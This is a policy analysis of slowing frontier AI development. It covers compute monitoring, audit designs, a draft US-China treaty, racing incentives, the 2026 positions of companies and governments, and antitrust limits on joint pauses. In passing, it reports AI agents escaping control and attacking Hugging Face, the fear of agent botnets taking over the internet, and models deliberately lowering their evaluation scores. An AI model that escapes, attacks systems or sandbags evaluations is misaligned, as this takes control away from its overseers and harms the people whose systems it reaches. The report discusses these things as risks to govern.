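Even a full rebound would not erase the time gained during the pause. A capability due one month into a one-year pause would arrive at least 11 months late, while one due in the eleventh month might arrive only a month or two late. The earlier estimate that a 12-month pause by all the American leaders would delay the frontier by 12 months is therefore correct for the day the pause ends, though a rebound could shorten that delay afterwards.

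A pause can also delay superintelligence but make its arrival more sudden. In Forethought's example, superintelligence would arrive about two years later if Plan A collapsed in 2033 than if an explosion had begun in 2030 and taken a year. But people would have only two weeks to respond during the explosion, instead of a year. Forethought points out that this does little harm if the original path was almost certain to end in disaster, but a great deal if compute shortages would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

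If everyone observed a one-year pause, the middle rows of the table seem the most plausible, with chip sales somewhere between flat and growing as usual. About three to six months of the delay would remain if governments then lifted every limit at once, and nearly the whole year would remain if they let companies return only to the normal pace of progress.

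## Could a slowdown be monitored and enforced?

Research caps, waiting periods and a staged return from a pause all depend on outsiders knowing how a company uses its chips. Most plans for enforcing a slowdown start with chips, because inspectors can count them.

### Who makes and owns the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can make the type that most AI chips use. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the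 fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through Taiwan for packaging, so outsiders can use customs records to estimate where they go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports one such estimate by Epoch AI, in which the United States acquired 72% of the AI compute bought since 2022 and 78% of that bought in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker.

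Ownership within the United States is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute ownership became more concentrated even as frontier capabilities spread to more developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a regulator could compare each developer's own records with its cloud provider's bills.

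The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the largest sites as of late November 2026, with Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for comparison. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
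| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Monitoring only data centers this large would miss most of the world's chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so large sites Epoch AI was tracking in July, some still under construction, were equivalent to about 27% of deployed AI compute. Three of them were in China. A site's size is also a poor guide to who is training what there. For example, Anthropic and two other AI companies use Colossus 2 alongside its owner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

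### Counting chips from a satellite

Horinger is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without a country's cooperation. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe how Epoch AI studied it:

1. They counted the cooling units on each roof in satellite images. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so they ruled out a zone with few cooling towers.
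2. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the four remaining buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing.
3. They looked for signs of use. Moving fans left coloured ghosts in some images, and one tower gave off what looked like water vapour. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
4. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill the buildings.

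The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at the time and 5.5% of its newer one. Satellites can therefore reveal a large site and its approximate size, but not the exact count that a treaty would need.

Construction of a new data center can give plenty of warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. A government planning to cheat on a two-year slowdown with a new site like this would have little time left to use it. Existing buildings are a bigger worry, since their owners could change what is inside without much visible construction.

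Some claims about Chinese sites are hard to reconcile with this picture. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai had finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If the site has as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Either most of the site is still empty, or Z.ai has large supplies from elsewhere. Inspectors could find out which is true in a day, but without inspections the question may stay disputed for months.

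### Export controls and smuggling

American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips and to the machines for making them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at about 25-fold.

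Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The company stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign HBM and unfinished processors in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China produced for it, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

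Smuggled finished chips are harder to assess, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its figures for Chinese ownership. China's true share is therefore somewhat higher than those figures show, and the American advantage is somewhat smaller.

A change in American policy could matter more than smuggling. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sale would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's current output.

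Export controls keep followers short of chips, which allows a slowdown by the leaders to last longer. But they do not show how anyone uses the chips already sold, and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like "know your customer" rules, which make sellers check who is buying, as banks do.

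### Auditing companies within one country

A government that wants to slow its own companies has a much easier task, because it can demand their records. Larsen and Dean, who proposed the 15% research compute cap, designed a system for checking it:

1. *Logging.* The company records every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who started it. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data.
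2. *Classification.* AI systems and staff sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how many were idle.
3. *Publication.* The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities, for example 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be picked.
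4. *Audit.* An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The example company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities. That includes 64% for capabilities research and 2% for serving customers in ways that produce answers later used in training. Another 19% serves customers, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. The paced version of the company uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for customers.

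The random sample is more powerful than it looks. If a fraction f of the compute classed as unrelated to capabilities were really capabilities work, the chance that 30 independent draws would all miss it is

(1 − f)³⁰.

If a company misclassifies a tenth of its compute, the chance that the audit misses it is only 4%. If it misclassifies a twentieth, the chance is 21% for one report and 5% over two. These figures assume that an auditor who reads about a misclassified project would recognise it, which is the harder part. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research, and that a company could gradually become too generous in its classifications without anyone intending to lie.

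Larsen and Dean consider this basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. If returns diminish as the AI Futures Model assumes, the company's research effort would be about 14% higher than intended. The cap would still have most of its effect, since the company would otherwise have used 66%.

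The 6% estimate comes from a design that its authors published quickly and with little confidence in the details. It also covers only compute that auditors know about, so they would need to check for outside suppliers and affiliated companies. But enforcement could use ordinary legal tools. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires of frontier developers, and later moving the figures into financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability. Executives would then have a personal reason to make sure their staff weren't hiding anything.

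The same records would help enforce other limits. A rule that bars a new model from AI research for 60 days is easy to break if nobody can tell which jobs the model is running.

### A draft treaty between the United States and China

Governments do not trust each other's auditors, so an international agreement needs more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. That goal is far more ambitious than pacing, but a shorter agreement could use many of the same parts.

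The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under them would set detailed rules and receive reports. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
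| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

For a run that needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list. A new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

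The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, so it would stop all frontier training. They chose such a low limit to allow for better training methods that need less compute. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap warships they already had.

Every cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep large data centres where they were, but they would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could destroy them only under supervision. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making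 chips.

Registered chips could still run existing models. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for training by installing cameras, measuring electricity and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would also make training harder. If inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

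Chips that report on their own use would make monitoring less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. An agreement signed sooner would need inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Tracking them might not be enough, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI unnoticed, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

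To deal with suspected cheating, the draft provides for surprise inspections within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country, and asylum for whistleblowers. A serious weakness is that an inspection requires the consent of the whole executive council, and as long as the council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is modelled, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

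A blocked inspection would still be informative, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which might include pre-emptive force. But the council decides by consensus, so the main deterrent for the United States or China would be the risk that the other side would stop complying.

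Countries outside the treaty could not buy chips from its members. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. A couple of years is too short for a ban meant to last decades, but long enough for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants.

### What could a hidden project do?

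No inspection system would find every chip, so the next table estimates how much someone could do with the ones it missed. It extends the calculation behind the 16-chip limit, which assumes that H100s run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard a site of each size would be to find.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP run | Time for a run the size of GPT-4's | Time for a run the size of Grok-3's | Detection |
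|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 42 years | Over 900 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | 7 years | 147 years | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months | 15 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 25 days | 18 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2.5 days | 54 days | Easy |

A hidden project small enough to escape notice could not match even an early 2025 frontier model within a two-year slowdown, at least with early 2025 methods. It would also need compute for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so a project that had to find its own methods might take several times as long as shown in the table.

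Scher and colleagues stress that the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If inspectors failed to find 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips could be used to repeat Grok-3's training in under a month. A single site holding them all would be more than twice the size of Horinger and hard to hide, but the chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over many small sites.

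Scattered chips are less useful for training because training requires chips to exchange results constantly, and links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building. Better methods could reduce this disadvantage, so the draft treaty restricts research on them and counts chips with fast connections as one cluster even if they are in different places. Scattered training is a bigger threat to a long ban than to a short slowdown because a project would first need time to gather the chips and get such methods to work at frontier scale.

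### How long does a limit last?

Every limit based on compute weakens as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to lower both the training threshold and the size of cluster they monitor at the same rate.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. A cluster of N chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after

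log(100,000/N) / log *a* years.

| Cluster that would be enough | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Rules on research halve the exponential rate | Compute needed falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 15.9 years | 3.8 years |

If an ordinary company or university data centre has about 1,000 H100-equivalents, the limit would have to cover such data centres after a little over four years at the threefold rate. After eight years, it would have to cover clusters smaller than those in the draft treaty's register. Later still, it would have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these and think they should not.

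A two-year slowdown would avoid most of this problem. At the threefold yearly rate, the cluster needed would shrink from 100,000 chips to about 11,000, which intelligence agencies could probably still find. But that rate is an average, and a single discovery can exceed it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such discovery could make a limit that seemed safe useless with little warning.

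The treaty's compute limits would also become less effective over time. Grok-3 used about 460 times the compute at which the ban begins. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a legal training run could match Grok-3 in about autumn 2030, 5.6 years after its release. A long ban must therefore restrict research as well, even though that is the hardest part to enforce.

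A government that only wanted to slow progress could leave the threshold where it was. If a fixed limit stopped the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the largest training runs while methods kept improving threefold a year, progress in effective compute would continue at about two-fifths of its normal rate. But more and more developers would reach a fixed limit, and inspectors who began with a few companies would soon have dozens to watch. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

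### Models that are already public

The draft treaty would not stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded, only from improving them substantially. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had public weights. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could reach the treaty's limit on further training in 73 days, so the rule would depend partly on the honesty of people with small clusters.

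The largest open models are easier to contain than smaller ones. The treaty also limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Kimi K3 would not fit, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. Smaller models would fit, and they get better every year.

A slowdown can leave existing models in use if they don't help much in building better ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running then-current models would not obviously advance AI much. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research. By the treaty's logic, governments would now have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

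Monitoring the use of AI for AI research is much harder. Training a model and answering a customer look different in a data centre's network traffic, but helping with an AI experiment and helping with other software may look the same. The audit by Larsen and Dean could tell these apart within a cooperative company by recording who started each job and why. It would not work for open models on private computers, though research with those would also need chips for experiments. The longer governments wait, the more enforcement has to cover the use of AI, which is the strongest technical reason to think it is getting late for a slowdown.

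### What should a limit measure?

The great advantage of basing a limit on compute is that regulators can know how much a model will use before it exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but note that nobody can confidently predict them before training. But compute is a poor guide to capability, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 showed, and a limit on training compute does not cover the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

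Benchmark scores measure something closer to what people worry about, but they are available only after at least some training. Benchmarks also saturate, as FrontierMath nearly did when models reached 94%. Evaluators would also have to detect scores deliberately lowered by the company or by the model itself.

A ceiling on risk, such as the 1% a month in the AI Futures Project's example, limits the danger directly. It can take account of security and safeguards, so a careful company could go further than a careless one. But there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, and honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten or more. Courts and rival governments would find such a limit hard to apply.

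OpenAI proposed another measure on 30 November 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of limits, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

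(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and it tends to fall smoothly as developers use more training compute. It has no pass mark that models soon reach. An evaluator could measure it in a short test on unpublished text. Comparing models that split text into tokens differently would require a common unit, such as the score per character.

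Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The most serious objection to a perplexity limit is probably that reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of text. The limit would restrain pre-training but leave companies free to make progress through post-training, which already accounts for much of the recent improvement.

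Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only limit are strong, but perplexity could still help auditors check a limit on compute. If a model predicted text much better than its reported training compute would suggest, the company would have either used more compute than it reported or found a better method, and auditors would want to know which.

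## Would companies and governments agree to slow down?

Inspectors can do little without the consent of the companies and governments they inspect. Their consent depends on what each could gain by racing and what it expects its rivals to do.

### When racing pays

Game theory has two standard models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The table gives one side's payoffs in invented units, and the other side faces the same choice.

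| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

The two games differ only in what a side gets by racing while its rival holds back. That payoff depends largely on what the side believes about the technology. A government that expects to control superintelligence will put a high value on reaching it alone. If a government thinks racing has a probability p of ending in a disaster worth 0, the payoff of 4 falls to 4(1 − p), which is less than 3 once p exceeds 25%. Grace's and Carlsmith's examples work the same way with other numbers.

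Two governments in a stag hunt may still race. If a government believes its rival will slow down with probability q, the expected value of slowing down is 3q and the expected value of racing is 1 + q. It should therefore slow down only if q is above 50%.

Verification can change the game as well as build confidence. Take the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose each side has a probability d of catching a cheat early enough to resume racing with nothing lost. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3d on average, which is below 3 if d is more than a third. The side that kept its word gets d instead of 0. Slowing down is the better choice if

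q > (1 − d)/(2d).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed that the rival will slow down |
|---|---|
| A third or less | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 13% |

Inspections that catch cheating only half the time could be enough to deter it, as long as they catch it early. They would need to catch it more often if a cheater could keep a useful head start after being discovered.

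Real slowdowns also involve more than two parties. If five developers agree to pause and each is 90% likely to comply, each can be only 66% confident that the other four will all comply. A law that binds all five removes much of this doubt.

The table also gives both sides the same payoffs. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position keeps the leader ahead, so a follower may value it at less than 3. If a follower in the stag hunt valued it at 1.5, it would prefer the 2 it gets from racing while the leader slows. It would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it feared disaster as much as the leader did.

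### Where the companies stood in 2026

Anthropic has described its preferences in stag-hunt terms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company added that stopping alone would only change who was in front. The offer commits Anthropic to little for now, because nobody has set up the verification it depends on.

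In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the option would exist, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

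John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt because a developer that secretly wants to slow down gives its rivals no reason to do the same. Many signatories probably own shares in their employers, which makes their support a little more convincing. But they signed as individuals, and the letter does not commit any company to anything.

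Amodei went further on 12 September in his first essay on pacing, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

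His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

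Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Such endorsements are easy to make. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter but kept developing AI, and earlier in 2026 a sceptic quoted in Scientific American said that Musk "would never slow down".

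On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. A law would address the problem of the fifth developer better than any promise.

Altman published his own essay the same day. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". A company that has accepted a competitive disadvantage to slow down gives its rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that has only written about slowing down. Outsiders cannot measure that disadvantage, though, and OpenAI's known training pauses followed escapes that it had to deal with anyway. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than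 give up human control. If they mean it, they value winning a dangerous race less than the prisoner's dilemma assumes.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open, and objected to the idea that only a few companies should build it. A long pause would also greatly reduce Nvidia's sales.

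David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually by making it harder for new companies to compete. Critics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Still, a speed limit that applied only at the frontier would restrict the companies asking for it and leave smaller ones free to catch up. The charge is more plausible against a rule that makes every developer pay for expensive audits.

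### The White House accord

The American government preferred voluntary measures. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold them accountable but also stay ahead of China. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

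On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord contained four commitments without dates. The administration's AI task force agreed some dates with the six companies on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

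| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house group to watch for unsafe models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

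According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to a year in which agents escaped, but none of this limits how much compute a company may use, how fast it may improve its models or how soon it may use a new model for research. A company could therefore meet every deadline while developing AI as fast as it can.

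The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, which own large shares of the world's AI compute, have not signed.

The accord could still help a later slowdown. Its auditors will learn how the companies' systems work, and they could also check compute records if a law required it. Because the deadlines are short, it will be clear fairly soon whether six rivals can keep a modest joint promise. If they can't, there is little reason to expect them to keep a promise as expensive as slowing down.

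### China's public position

Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's September call within days. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes a Global Times editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times is state-run and usually combative, so its editorials indicate what Beijing is happy to have said in public, but they are not reliable evidence of its leaders' private views.

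The essay made this reaction likely. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". To Beijing, this looks like a request to stay behind permanently. The analysts Global Times interviewed added that the American companies were still speeding up their compute purchases, new models and preparations to sell shares.

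Other Chinese sources take the danger seriously. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, speakers were working out how to provide the "security" that President Xi Jinping wants alongside "prosperity", according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards might slow a careless company, but they do not limit the pace of development.

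*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, but it makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have never considered the danger or that they regard all talk of it as an American trick.

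Senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

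Yet both support some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

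Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement, since an AI that builds its own successor could change that successor's goals. China and the United States might therefore agree more easily on rules for automated AI research than on a general slowdown. Narrow rules would also do less to preserve the American lead, because companies could continue their other work.

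After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI risks, where they could discuss a slowdown, and a system for notifying each other of incidents. Kanchwala notes that the status of both is unclear, and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gong suggested starting with a shared definition of an AI accident, a modest step that any inspection scheme would need.

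### What would an American pause tell Beijing?

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing would follow an American pause or exploit it, partly because they disagree about how it would interpret American restraint.

An act is stronger evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose Chinese leaders initially see a 30% chance that American leaders really fear frontier AI. The table uses invented probabilities and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

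| American action | Chance if the fear is real | Chance if it is not | Beijing's new belief that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay calling for a slowdown | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| A one-year pause | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| A one-year pause with tighter chip controls | 50% | 30% | 42% |

The last row shows why Chinese critics concentrate on chips. If export controls stopped China from catching up, the United States could pause without losing much of its lead, so a pause would be weaker evidence of American fears.

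American supporters of a slowdown therefore face a trade-off. Keeping export controls would let a pause last longer if China races, but relaxing them would give China more reason not to race. Analysts who think Beijing is determined to win will want to keep the controls, while those who think it mainly fears permanent inferiority may want to offer to relax them as part of a deal. Amodei combines strict controls with an attempt at cooperation. This is safer if cooperation fails, but the controls probably make failure more likely.

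Even if Chinese leaders believed that American fears about AI were sincere, they might decide the fears were mistaken and treat an American pause as an opportunity.

The attempt to ban biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. President Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and this helped produce a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. The American renunciation was real and expensive, but the Soviet Union had no way to check it.

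### Competition law

American law may forbid the companies to agree to a pause even if they all want one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead points out that an agreement to limit output is a standard example of the illegal kind, and that a joint pause is in form an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

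The risk to the companies depends on the design. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer and others working on similar models pause if the developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Design | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
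| Shared auditor | Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Formal agreement | The companies promise one another to stop | High, because a court may consider it illegal per se |

Under antitrust law, the features that would make a pause work also count against the companies that agree to it, because commitments, notification, checks and penalties for leaving all help to prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

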